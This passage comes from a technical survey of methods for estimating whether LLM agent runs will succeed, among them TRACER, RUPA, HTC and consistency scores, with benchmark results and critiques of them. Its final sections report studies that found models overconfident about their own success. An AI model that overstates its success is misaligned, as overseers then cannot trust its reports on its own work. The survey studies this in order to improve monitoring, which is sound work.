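TRACER might miss this doubt. If the uncertain token is the "17" in the date, the filter for digits discards it. The incoherence signals can also mislead, because the messages in a good exchange aren't always similar. When the agent asks which Saturday the customer means and she replies "the 10th", the two messages may look quite different even though she answered the question.

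The tests covered all three domains of τ²-bench, with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain. Its mean was 0.726, compared with 0.609 for semantic entropy, 0.567 for normalised entropy, 0.564 for SAUP and 0.508 for self-reported confidence. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.04 to 0.20.

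The comparison is somewhat uneven, since Tayebati and colleagues used runs with known outcomes to tune TRACER's three signal weights, K and w, whereas scores such as entropy have no comparable settings. The airline domain has only 50 tasks for both tuning and testing. Their ablation also gives little evidence about the emphasis on the worst steps. Adding the signals within each step instead of taking the largest reduced the mean AUROC only to 0.702, but they did not compare the worst-steps formula with a plain mean across steps. Much of the gain may therefore come from the signals themselves.

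Some of it may come from run length. The worst step in a long run tends to be worse than the worst step in a short one, and longer runs give more chances for repetition. The evidence for early warning has a similar weakness. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, TRACER raised an alarm within the first 20% of the run in 97.3% of failed runs, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy. However, the first 20% is ten steps in a 50-step run and three in a 15-step run. Tayebati and colleagues also give no rate of false alarms on successful runs. TRACER's AUROC in this setting was 0.673, so a threshold that catches nearly every failure would probably flag many successes.

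### RUPA: a graph in place of a sequence

A mistake in step 2 may matter to step 9 and have nothing to do with the steps between them. RUPA, short for relational uncertainty propagation for agents, therefore links steps by how they relate, and lets uncertainty flow along the links. In this method, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, treat each message, action, tool call and observation as a node in a graph. They define seven kinds of link:

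| Link | What it connects the current step to |
|---|---|
| Sequential | The step just before it |
| Latest | The most recent observation or user instruction |
| Repetition | An earlier step with similar reasoning or tool use |
| Progression | A step whose solution it extends |
| Parallel | An alternative approach to the same problem |
| Feedback | An observation that reports a failure |
| Goal alignment | The original task |

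RUPA creates these links with simple rules. It uses an embedding model to compare the meanings of steps and looks for cue words, such as "therefore" for progression, "instead" for an alternative and "timeout" for a failure. The strength of a link depends on its type, ranging from 0.35 for mere sequence to 0.95 for repetition. RUPA adjusts these strengths according to how much each relation varies across unlabelled runs, and gives older steps less weight.

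The agent's own steps start with their predictive entropy. Observations start with a risk based on visible problems such as errors, empty replies and contradictions. The score of step t is then:

Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ

Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty. Gₜ is a weighted average of the linked earlier steps' stored uncertainty plus any mismatch with the goal. mₜ is an average over all earlier steps that gives more weight to recent ones. The result, Rₜ, then feeds into later steps.

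Unlike UProp's score, this one grows with run length even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose every step has an uncertainty of 0.10, matches the goal perfectly and links only to the step before. With the default settings, the first five scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.44. A run-level score computed from these values would rank a long run as riskier than a short one with identical steps.

Ma and colleagues ran six open-weight models on τ²-bench, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and GAIA. The AUROCs below are averages over the three benchmarks.

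| Model | Entropy | SAUP | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

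RUPA had the best average score for every model, by 0.010 to 0.048, and scored highest in 14 of the 18 individual comparisons. Its clearest loss was with GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where it scored 0.577 and UProp scored 0.716. The choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of method, as even plain entropy with Gemma 4 31B scored higher than RUPA with any model outside the Gemma family.

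The baselines may be weaker here than in their original form, because Ma and colleagues had to reimplement SAUP and UProp from the published descriptions and gave repeated-sampling methods only three samples per query. UProp's defaults are ten paths and ten samples per step.

Several results suggest that RUPA detects more than run length. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the real links with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, even though random links would also let uncertainty build up. Removing propagation lowered it to 0.689. RUPA also outperformed the other methods when every method used only a fixed number of steps from the start of each run, which removes most differences in length.

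Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the agent drafted several actions at each step and chose the one with the lowest score. All the candidates share the same history, so run length can't affect the choice. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B completed 21.3% of tasks using RUPA's scores, 15.0% using SAUP's and 10.5% when it chose at random. On GAIA, the gain over random choice was smaller, from 26.1% to 29.7%.

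One of Ma and colleagues' preliminary results still needs a length baseline. On airline tasks, the probability that Qwen3.5-27B assigned to its own text predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.205. This is far from random, since reversing the ranking would give 0.795, though they describe it as close to random. They may have used the score in the wrong direction. Alternatively, successful runs may have been longer than failed ones, which would lower their scores because the probability of a text shrinks with every token.

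RUPA's link strengths are not probabilities, so its score can't be read directly as a chance of failure. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) models a planner, an evaluator and a generator as a Bayesian network, whose score could be read that way. A table gives the probability that each stage succeeds, given the outcomes of the stages it depends on. This is manageable with three fixed stages, but much harder when the agent chooses its steps as it goes.

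### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a developer must have before using them:

| Method | Token probabilities | Extra samples | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Only if the step scores use them | Only if the step scores use them | None |
| SAUP, distance weights | Yes, with the default step score | None | None |
| SAUP, learned weights | Yes, with the default step score | None | Hand-labelled steps |
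| UProp | Yes | Ten paths, ten samples per step | None |
| TRACER | Optional | None | Outcomes of past runs, for tuning |
| RUPA | Yes | None | None, but needs unlabelled runs |

If a model's provider hides token probabilities, the remaining options are TRACER without its surprise signal or a fixed rule applied to the agent's stated confidence. None of the four methods produces a run confidence in the strict sense, meaning a probability that the run succeeds. A TRACER score of 0.53 ranks one run against others, but estimating how often runs with that score succeed requires finished runs with known outcomes.

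## Fitting a confidence estimator to finished runs

A developer with finished runs whose outcomes are known can fit a formula to them instead of designing one by hand. The developer describes each run by a list of numbers, called features, and fits a model that predicts from the features whether the run succeeded. The model's output is then a run confidence in the strict sense.

### Features of a whole run

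Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It condenses the token probabilities from all the agent's steps into 48 features, in four families:

| Family | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Changes in confidence between tokens and between steps |
| Position | 14 | Confidence and its spread at the first and last steps |
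| Stability | 10 | How the spread within each step varies over the run |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, and tokens per step |

In the airline run with one doubtful step, the confidences, treated here as average token probabilities, are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.50 and 0.99. The first and last are both high and differ by only 0.01. But the largest fall between consecutive steps is 0.46, compared with 0 in the steady run.

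HTC feeds the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a logistic regression:

confidence = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting sets the intercept b and the weights w so that the confidences match the known outcomes as closely as possible. Suppose b = 1 and the only non-zero weight is −4, on the size of the largest fall. The steady run then gets a confidence of σ(1) = 0.73, and the doubtful run gets σ(−0.84) = 0.30.

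With 48 weights and only a few hundred runs, the model could fit noise in the data. One version of HTC therefore shrinks all the weights, and a reduced version sets many of them to zero. The reduced version kept about 5 features on GAIA and 23 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It had the better Brier score on all eight benchmarks. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that adding features can't make the best possible predictor worse, because the proof doesn't apply to a model fitted to a few hundred runs.

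### Results on eight benchmarks

The agent answered questions by writing Python code that could call tools such as web search. The questions came from eight benchmarks: three that test factual knowledge (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four with hard academic questions (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam), and GAIA. GAIA supplied 165 runs and the others about 500 each. A judge model labelled the answers, and on a sample its labels matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time.

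The table compares reduced HTC with the average token probability of the last step, after rescaling to improve its calibration.

| Benchmark | ECE, last step | ECE, HTC | AUROC, last step | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

Across all eight benchmarks, HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.64 on HLE to 0.82 on MATH500, and its ECE was worst on GAIA, at 0.142.

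The very large improvement in ECE on HLE is probably due more to the baseline than to HTC. The baseline, temperature scaling, normally divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number, which can pull 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. HTC's Brier score of 0.090 and its modest AUROC suggest that the agent got only about a tenth of the HLE questions right, in which case a constant confidence of 0.1 would also have a Brier score of 0.09. HTC can learn this low success rate through its intercept, but so could a baseline with an intercept. The gains in AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that HTC's features help, because temperature scaling barely affects ranking.

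The tasks in all eight benchmarks end in an answer that a judge can compare with a reference, so the results don't show how well HTC would work for an agent that changes bookings or edits files.

### Which features mattered

Zhang and colleagues fitted the reduced model five times on each benchmark and recorded which feature had the largest weight. It was most often a Position feature, but no single feature had the largest weight in more than 5 of the 40 fits. On GPQA the model relied mainly on the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA the weights were spread across several feature families. These weights need some caution because, by the paper's definitions, four of the 48 features are copies of others under different names, so weight can move from one copy to another without changing any prediction.

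They also pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and fitted a separate model to each family of features. The AUROC was 0.828 for Stability, 0.823 for Position, 0.794 for Dynamics and 0.783 for Structure. All 48 features together reached 0.843, so most of the information in one family is also available from another.

The pooled figures are higher than HTC's results on the same individual benchmarks, where AUROC with all 48 features averaged 0.71. A pooled model can reach a high AUROC by distinguishing HLE runs, which usually fail, from MATH500 runs, which usually succeed. The Structure family contains only measures of length, and its score of 0.783 suggests that length alone could predict success fairly well when tasks are mixed.

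### Transfer to other tasks

Labelled runs are expensive, so a developer would like to fit the estimator once and reuse it. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues, who fitted reduced HTC on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another, using GPT-4.1. The figures in brackets are for an estimator fitted on the target benchmark itself.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
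| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 (0.055) | 0.689 (0.665) |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |

In the last row, the ranking was as good as before, but the probabilities became useless. A difference in success rates could explain this, and if so, it is easy to correct. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of the old tasks (odds of 4) and 10% of the new ones (odds of 1/9). The odds have fallen by a factor of 36, so a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9) should become 0.2 (odds of 9/36). In the regression, this changes only the intercept, which a developer can estimate from far fewer runs than it would take to refit all 48 weights. The correction is exact if successful runs have the same mix of features in both settings, and so do failed runs. It can't help much where the ranking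 has degraded, as it did on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general calibrator to the seven other benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was better than that of a model fitted on GAIA's own 165 runs (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

### Transfer to another agent

HTC improved on the baselines for each of six models and in two agent frameworks, but the transfer tests applied a fitted calibrator only to new datasets, not to new models. A calibrator fitted to one model may work poorly on another for several reasons. One model may give its tokens a probability of 0.95 where another gives 0.8 for work of the same quality. A 30-step run may be routine for an agent that checks everything but a sign of problems in one that normally finishes in five. Even when two agents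 have identical histories, one may recover from an error that the other cannot, so the correct confidence would differ.

The transfers between datasets suggest that calibration can depend strongly on the model that produced the runs. A calibrator fitted on SimpleQA and applied to MATH500 had an ECE of 0.081 when both sets of runs came from GPT-4.1 and 0.476 when both came from GPT-4o, although its AUROC was higher with GPT-4o. The filter by Broecker and colleagues carried over between small models, but it scored single calls rather than finished runs.

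### Estimating success partway through a run

HTC takes a complete run as input, but an agent deciding whether to continue needs an estimate based on the history so far. *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026) proposes labeling each step by type, such as retrieval or computation, and searching for patterns such as confidence that stays high throughout retrieval. A classifier could check for these patterns in an unfinished run, but the paper is a thesis proposal, and its experiments on agents have not been done yet.

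A more direct method is to save the state of the task, let the agent continue from it several times, and count the successes. These continuations are called rollouts. If 7 of 10 succeed, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145

The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 0.40 to 0.89. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 rollouts. Like UProp, this method needs a resettable copy of the environment.

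*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the chance that one attempt succeeds from the chance that several attempts all succeed. If 7 of 10 runs succeed, the estimated chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.29, because 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes. Cubing the success rate of 0.7 gives 0.34, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

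Rollouts are usually too slow for live use, but they can provide labels for training a faster model. The developer takes many histories, runs a few continuations from each, and trains the model to predict the share that succeed. This produces a process reward model that needs only one evaluation per step. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average label among similar histories, so the labels can be rough, and even one continuation per history can work when there are enough histories. The developer can also label every history in a run with that run's outcome, which requires no extra continuations.

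A process reward model trained on labels for whether each step was correct may not predict whether the run will succeed, because it will give a low score even to an error that the agent nearly always repairs.

An estimator has few examples of late steps to learn from. Suppose a developer has 400 runs, and a tenth of the remaining runs end at each step. The runs contain about 4,000 histories, but these share only 400 outcomes. About 49 runs continue past step 20, and 17 past step 30. With 17 runs, even a simple estimate of the success rate has a standard error of 0.12 if the rate is 50%. These longer runs are also unusual, because the runs in which the agent solved the task easily have already ended. An estimator fitted mostly to early steps can therefore be wrong late in a run, and Lin and colleagues found that pooling all the steps can hide the resulting overconfidence.

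### A Markov chain over working states

Another way to use scarce data is to share it between steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* groups steps into a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Retries at step 4 and step 30 then both help estimate the probabilities of what follows a retry.

Suppose an agent has two working states, searching and acting, and a run ends in success or failure:

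| From | To searching | To acting | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Acting | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between working states and r the probabilities of going straight to success. The chance of eventual success from each state is (I − Q)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Here:

Q = [0.3 0.6; 0.1 0], r = [0; 0.8]

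(I − Q)⁻¹ = (1/0.64) × [1 0.6; 0.1 0.7]

(I − Q)⁻¹r = [0.75; 0.875]

The agent succeeds 75% of the time when it starts in the searching state and 87.5% when it starts in the acting state. The inverse matrix gives the expected number of visits to each state. Starting from searching, the agent visits the acting state 0.9375 times on average, and each visit leads directly to success with probability 0.8, which again gives 0.9375 × 0.8 = 0.75.

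The same chain can be used to estimate the effect of a step limit or a proposed change. An agent that starts in the searching state and has only four steps succeeds with probability of about 0.70. If a backup search tool prevented half of the failures in the searching state, and the agent searched again instead, the probability of eventual success would rise from 0.75 to about 0.81, assuming the other probabilities stayed the same.

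To estimate the probabilities, Tran-Truong and Le count the transitions in finished runs and add 1 to each count, so that an event absent from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. If all six recorded exits from the acting state ended in success, the estimated probability of success would be (6 + 1)/(6 + 4) = 0.7, not 1.

They accept a chain only if it passes two tests. The memory test checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one would improve predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. The timing test compares predicted and observed times to success, using only the successful runs, so it can't detect a wrong overall success rate. On simulated runs where each state depended on the previous two, the memory test rejected the chain for all 15 datasets and the timing test for none.

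In a separate test on unseen runs from seven datasets, the predicted share of runs that succeed within any given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. However, Tran-Truong and Le generated those runs from Markov chains, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain but doesn't show that real agents behave like one. The airline agent is a reason to doubt that they do, because it reaches the same "charging the card" state whether it chose the right or the wrong Saturday, and the chain assigns both runs the same confidence.

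### A Bayesian network over stages

When a system has fixed stages, a developer may want to know both whether a run will fail and which stage is likely to cause the failure. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson and colleagues estimate a chance of success for a planner, an evaluator and a generator. For the first two, they measure how far repeated samples scatter around the chosen output. For the generator, they ask whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "yes". The run counts as a success only if all three stages succeed.

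Suppose the planner, evaluator and generator succeed independently with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90. The run confidence is their product, 0.684, so 31.6% of runs fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the evaluator was at fault in a failed run is 0.20/0.316 = 0.63, compared with 0.32 for the generator and 0.16 for the planner. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because several stages can fail in the same run. The developer would inspect the evaluator first, but this could be the wrong choice if the stage probabilities are inaccurate.

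On 200 HotpotQA questions, the network's AUROC was 0.716 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.724 with GPT-4.1-Nano, about 0.01 to 0.02 above the generator's signal alone. On StrategyQA, the planner and evaluator signals were worse than chance, and the network did worse than the generator's signal alone, with an ECE between 0.48 and 0.49. The rule that every stage must succeed gives a useless signal as much influence as a good one. A table of probabilities estimated from labelled runs could correct this, and could also account for a generator that succeeds despite a poor plan. But the table needs a row for every combination of stage outcomes, so three stages need 8 rows and ten need 1,024.

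A fitted estimator can't warn of a problem that its input signals don't reflect. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) applied a similar network to agents that build insurance risk models, using validation runs to convert token probabilities into stage confidences. When they corrupted the input data, the insurance models' prediction error rose by 17% to 21%, but average workflow confidence hardly changed: from 0.735 to 0.734 with Llama 2, from 0.551 to 0.557 with Llama 3.1, and from 0.601 to 0.583 with Qwen2.5.

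### Choosing, splitting and refreshing the data

Zhang and colleagues compared HTC with neural networks and other flexible models on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs. HTC had lower average error, and its results varied much less from one sample to another. A few hundred runs is a reasonable start for a simple model, but the number of runs in the rarer class matters more than the total. If an agent fails 10% of the time, 500 runs contain only 50 failures. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome per feature, which would allow five features here. Shrinking the weights makes it possible to use more features, but the number of failures still limits how many.

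The developer should split the data by task, not by run. Ten runs of each of 50 airline tasks make 500 runs, but a random split would put nearly every task in both the training and test sets. The estimator could then learn that long runs with a certain pattern of tool calls belong to task 17, which the agent always fails, and score very well on the test set but poorly on new tasks. Putting 30 tasks in the training set, 10 in a set for tuning and 10 in the test set avoids this. All the histories from one run must also stay in the same set. If the agent will face a new kind of work, the test set should be a whole domain left out of the estimator's training data, as GAIA was for the general calibrator.

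A change of model, prompt or tool can alter the features, the success rate or the relationship between them, so each change requires new labelled runs. Suppose that after an update the average confidence over 50 runs on different tasks is 0.80, but only 31 (62%) succeed. If the confidences were right, the success rate would have a standard error of at most 0.057, so a gap of 0.18 is too large to attribute to chance. If AUROC has not dropped, adjusting the intercept may be enough. If it has, the developer should refit the weights. However, 50 runs give only a rough estimate of AUROC.

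Using the estimator also changes the data available for the next fit. If people stop every run that scores below 0.5, they never learn how those runs would have ended, so the new training set contains only runs that the old estimator scored at 0.5 or higher. Letting a small random share of low-scoring runs finish, in a simulator if the actions are risky, keeps those cases in the data.

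## Asking the agent to judge its run, and running it again

A developer with no labelled runs can still get a score for a whole run. The simplest method, self-assessment, is to show the model the transcript and ask whether the task succeeded. Another is to run the task several more times and measure how closely the runs agree (a consistency score). Both methods score the run as a whole, so they need no aggregation rule.

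### Asking about the transcript

Bouchard and Chauhan tested two versions of the question. In P(True), the model must answer only TRUE or FALSE, and the score is the probability it gives to TRUE. In the stated version, the model gives a guess and the probability that the guess is right, so "No, 0.7" means a confidence of 0.3 that the run succeeded. The stated version works with any model because it doesn't need token probabilities, which P(True) requires.

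The transcript must not reveal whether the run succeeded, so Bouchard and Chauhan ended it at the agent's last action, before the customer could confirm that the request had been met, and withheld the benchmark's success criteria.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the airline agent's original run contains five types of action: messaging the customer, looking up the booking, reading the fare rules, changing the flight and charging the card. A rerun contains the same five and also searches for Saturday flights. The action-set overlap is the number of types the runs share, divided by the number that appear in either:

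5 / 6 ≈ 0.83

A second rerun messages the customer, looks up the booking, reads the rules and hands over to a colleague. Of the six types used in either this rerun or the original, three appear in both, so the overlap is 0.50. A third rerun uses the same five types as the original, for an overlap of 1. The consistency score is the average of the three overlaps, 0.78.

Like a comparison of single calls by action type, this score ignores arguments. It also ignores order, which edit distance takes into account by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. If the third rerun charged the card before changing the flight, it would differ from the original in two of five positions and score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues measure order separately, because an agent's work is harder to review and undo when its plan varies, even if the result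 is right.

An option that takes more compute is to have another model read both transcripts and decide whether they reach the same outcome. This judge should reject a rerun that booked a different Saturday and accept a harmless change in the order of steps. Bouchard and Chauhan checked their judge against the final databases for 1,365 pairs of runs. When it called two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 93% of the equivalent pairs. But they had to leave out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database check can't show whether two failures are the same.

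### How the methods compare

Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. They used 200 multi-turn requests from BFCL and the airline, telecom and retail tasks from τ²-bench. For each task, they recorded one run without random sampling and three more with some randomness. They then used the scores to predict whether the first run succeeded. The table shows AUROCs over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

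| Family | Scores tried | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC | Extra work per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 | None |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 | One model call |
| Agreement in actions | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 | Three runs |
| Agreement in final message | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 | Three runs |
| Judged outcome | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 | Three runs, three judge calls |

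These means overstate the performance of families with several scores, because each uses the best score in every combination, picked after the results are known. A developer has to choose a score in advance, so the next table fixes one score and averages its AUROC over the five models. The last column ranks runs by their number of turns, shortest first.

| Dataset | P(True) | Action-set overlap | Fewest turns |
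|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.79 | 0.72 | – |
| Airline | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Telecom | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Retail | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Over the three τ²-bench datasets, the judge of outcomes averages 0.68, counting turns 0.66, action-set overlap 0.64 and P(True) 0.59. Using three extra runs and a judge therefore does barely better than counting turns, which requires neither. Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine turn counts with the other scores, so those scores may still contain information that run length doesn't.

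Most differences between individual scores are within sampling error. A typical 95% interval extends about 0.10 on either side of the AUROC, or about 0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer than 20 runs of the rarer outcome. On airline tasks, the best consistency score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the gap was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.868 against 0.430).

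None of these scores can be read directly as a probability of success either. Across the 20 combinations, the ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.56 for P(True) and from 0.07 to 0.43 for the judge's score.

### Token probabilities that point the wrong way

Whether a higher token-probability score indicates success can depend on the dataset. Bouchard and Chauhan averaged the token probabilities within each turn of a GPT-4o mini run and used the lowest average as the run's score. The AUROC was 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where reversing the ranking would have given 0.76. Run length may be part of the reason, since the minimum tends to fall as a run gets longer. Successful runs were shorter than failed ones on retail (11.1 turns against 15.7) but longer on telecom (16.1 against 14.1).

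The aggregation rule matters as much. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. The intervals for 21 of those were entirely below 0.5, whereas we would expect about six if the scores contained no information.

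Bouchard and Chauhan also tried five scores adapted from SAUP. The best averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule kept fixed throughout. The adaptations used only the tokens of the agent's actions, measured distances with a general sentence encoder, and fitted the hidden Markov model without hand-labelled steps. The result is therefore not evidence against the original SAUP, but it shows that a developer can't assume the idea will work on a new kind of transcript.

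### Agreement on the same mistake

Like repeated samples of a single call, reruns can all make the same mistake. To measure how often this happens, Bouchard and Chauhan used a judge to compare pairs of runs across τ²-bench. The judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded.

These rates imply that agreement can mislead when an agent usually fails. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on every task. The expected agreement between a run and a rerun is then:

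- after a successful run: 0.95p + 0.22(1 − p)
- after a failed run: 0.22p + 0.40(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 these are 0.66 and 0.29, so agreement is a good sign. At p = 0.11 they are 0.30 and 0.38, so the failed run looks more trustworthy. The two are equal at a success rate of about 20%. This is a rough guide, because success rates vary between tasks and agreement rates vary between models, but it fits the worst cases. On telecom tasks, GPT-4o mini completed 11% and the judge's score had an AUROC of 0.34. Qwen2.5-7B never solved 31 of the 50 airline tasks in four attempts, and its action-set overlap had an AUROC of 0.22.

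Stronger models have the same problem on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs. Models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when their runs followed at most two different action sequences, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. But on the questions that models usually got wrong, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong, and roughly 70% of those were genuine repeated errors. Most answers to such questions are wrong by definition, but the result still means that agreement offers little protection on the questions where a developer would want it.

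Agreement between runs may be useful on average largely because it separates easy tasks from hard ones. Even on easy questions, consistent runs were more accurate than inconsistent ones by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but Claude showed no gain and was right more than 90% of the time either way. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, so rerunning did not change the outcome for more than two-thirds of the tasks.

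### Runs that can't be repeated

Suppose the airline agent has changed the flight and charged the customer £60. Three reruns on the live system could charge her another £180. They would also start from a booking already moved to Saturday, so they would not be attempts at the same task. And the scores would come too late to prevent any harm from the original run.

Like UProp and rollouts, reruns therefore need a resettable copy of the environment. This is easy for command-line tasks, because each attempt can start in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the files and programs. An airline would need a copy of its booking system and a simulated customer, since a real one won't repeat the conversation four times. Bouchard and Chauhan used a simulated customer, so their consistency scores also include variation in the simulator's messages. With a copy of the environment, the agent could do all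 its runs there first and act on the live system only if the runs agreed. However, Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed runs and did not test whether acting on the scores prevents errors.

Restarting from the middle of a run is harder, because the copy has to reach the same state as the original. *Executable Prefix Values* reports that 70 of 94 recorded runs could be replayed exactly. The other 24 printed values that differed each time.

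An agent can also resample its next action without carrying it out, which is safe on a live system. Bouchard and Chauhan had GPT-4o mini draw five alternatives at each of 647 decision points in the airline tasks. The best version had an AUROC of 0.588. Judging full reruns gave 0.647 for the same model and tasks, but with only 12 successful runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The resampling scores compared only the names or types of actions, and the names matched 92% of the time on average.

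This leaves self-assessment as the cheap method for many live agents, and its main weakness is overconfidence.

### Forecasts before and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python problems before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the problems by likelihood of success better than chance. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

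The next experiment tested whether experience helps. A model received nine contracts in sequence, each offering $1 for solving a problem and charging $1 for a failed attempt. It could solve half of the problems on average, and it saw the result of every contract it accepted. After nine contracts, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, but some had become much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, which raised its profits, even though its stated confidence had fallen only a little and it had not improved at ranking problems by how likely it was to solve them. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their own forecasts and some aversion to risk, so the forecasts were a bigger problem than the decisions based on them.

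Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a software project. Having finished the work, only four of the ten ranked their successes above their failures significantly better than they had after the first tool call. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. (Stated confidence also drifted during the runs.)

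In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found much the same on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model could read the project but not run any code. It estimated the chance of success before the attempt, after seeing the proposed change, or after being told to look for bugs in that change. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the true success rate, in percentage points, with the AUROC in brackets.

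| Model | Success rate | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 (0.62) | 39 (0.58) | 26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 (0.53) | 55 (0.51) | 40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 (0.64) | 34 (0.55) | 20 (0.64) |

Gemini's forecasts of success before starting averaged 99%. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after an ordinary review of the result. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. The pattern is suggestive, but with 100 tasks none of the individual differences is statistically significant.

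Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. In one case, an ordinary review gave 85% confidence to a one-line fix that failed, while the bug-hunting review found that another function would still drop the new field and gave 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), so it didn't help the model tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failures, though not significantly. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

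A developer who knows an agent's overall success rate can get a better (lower) Brier score than any of these forecasts by predicting that rate for every task. Always predicting 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex would score 0.23, while the model's own best score in the table's three conditions was 0.31. The constant forecast would score 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with the models' best scores of 0.51 and 0.26. A constant forecast can't rank tasks, but the models' rankings were weak too.

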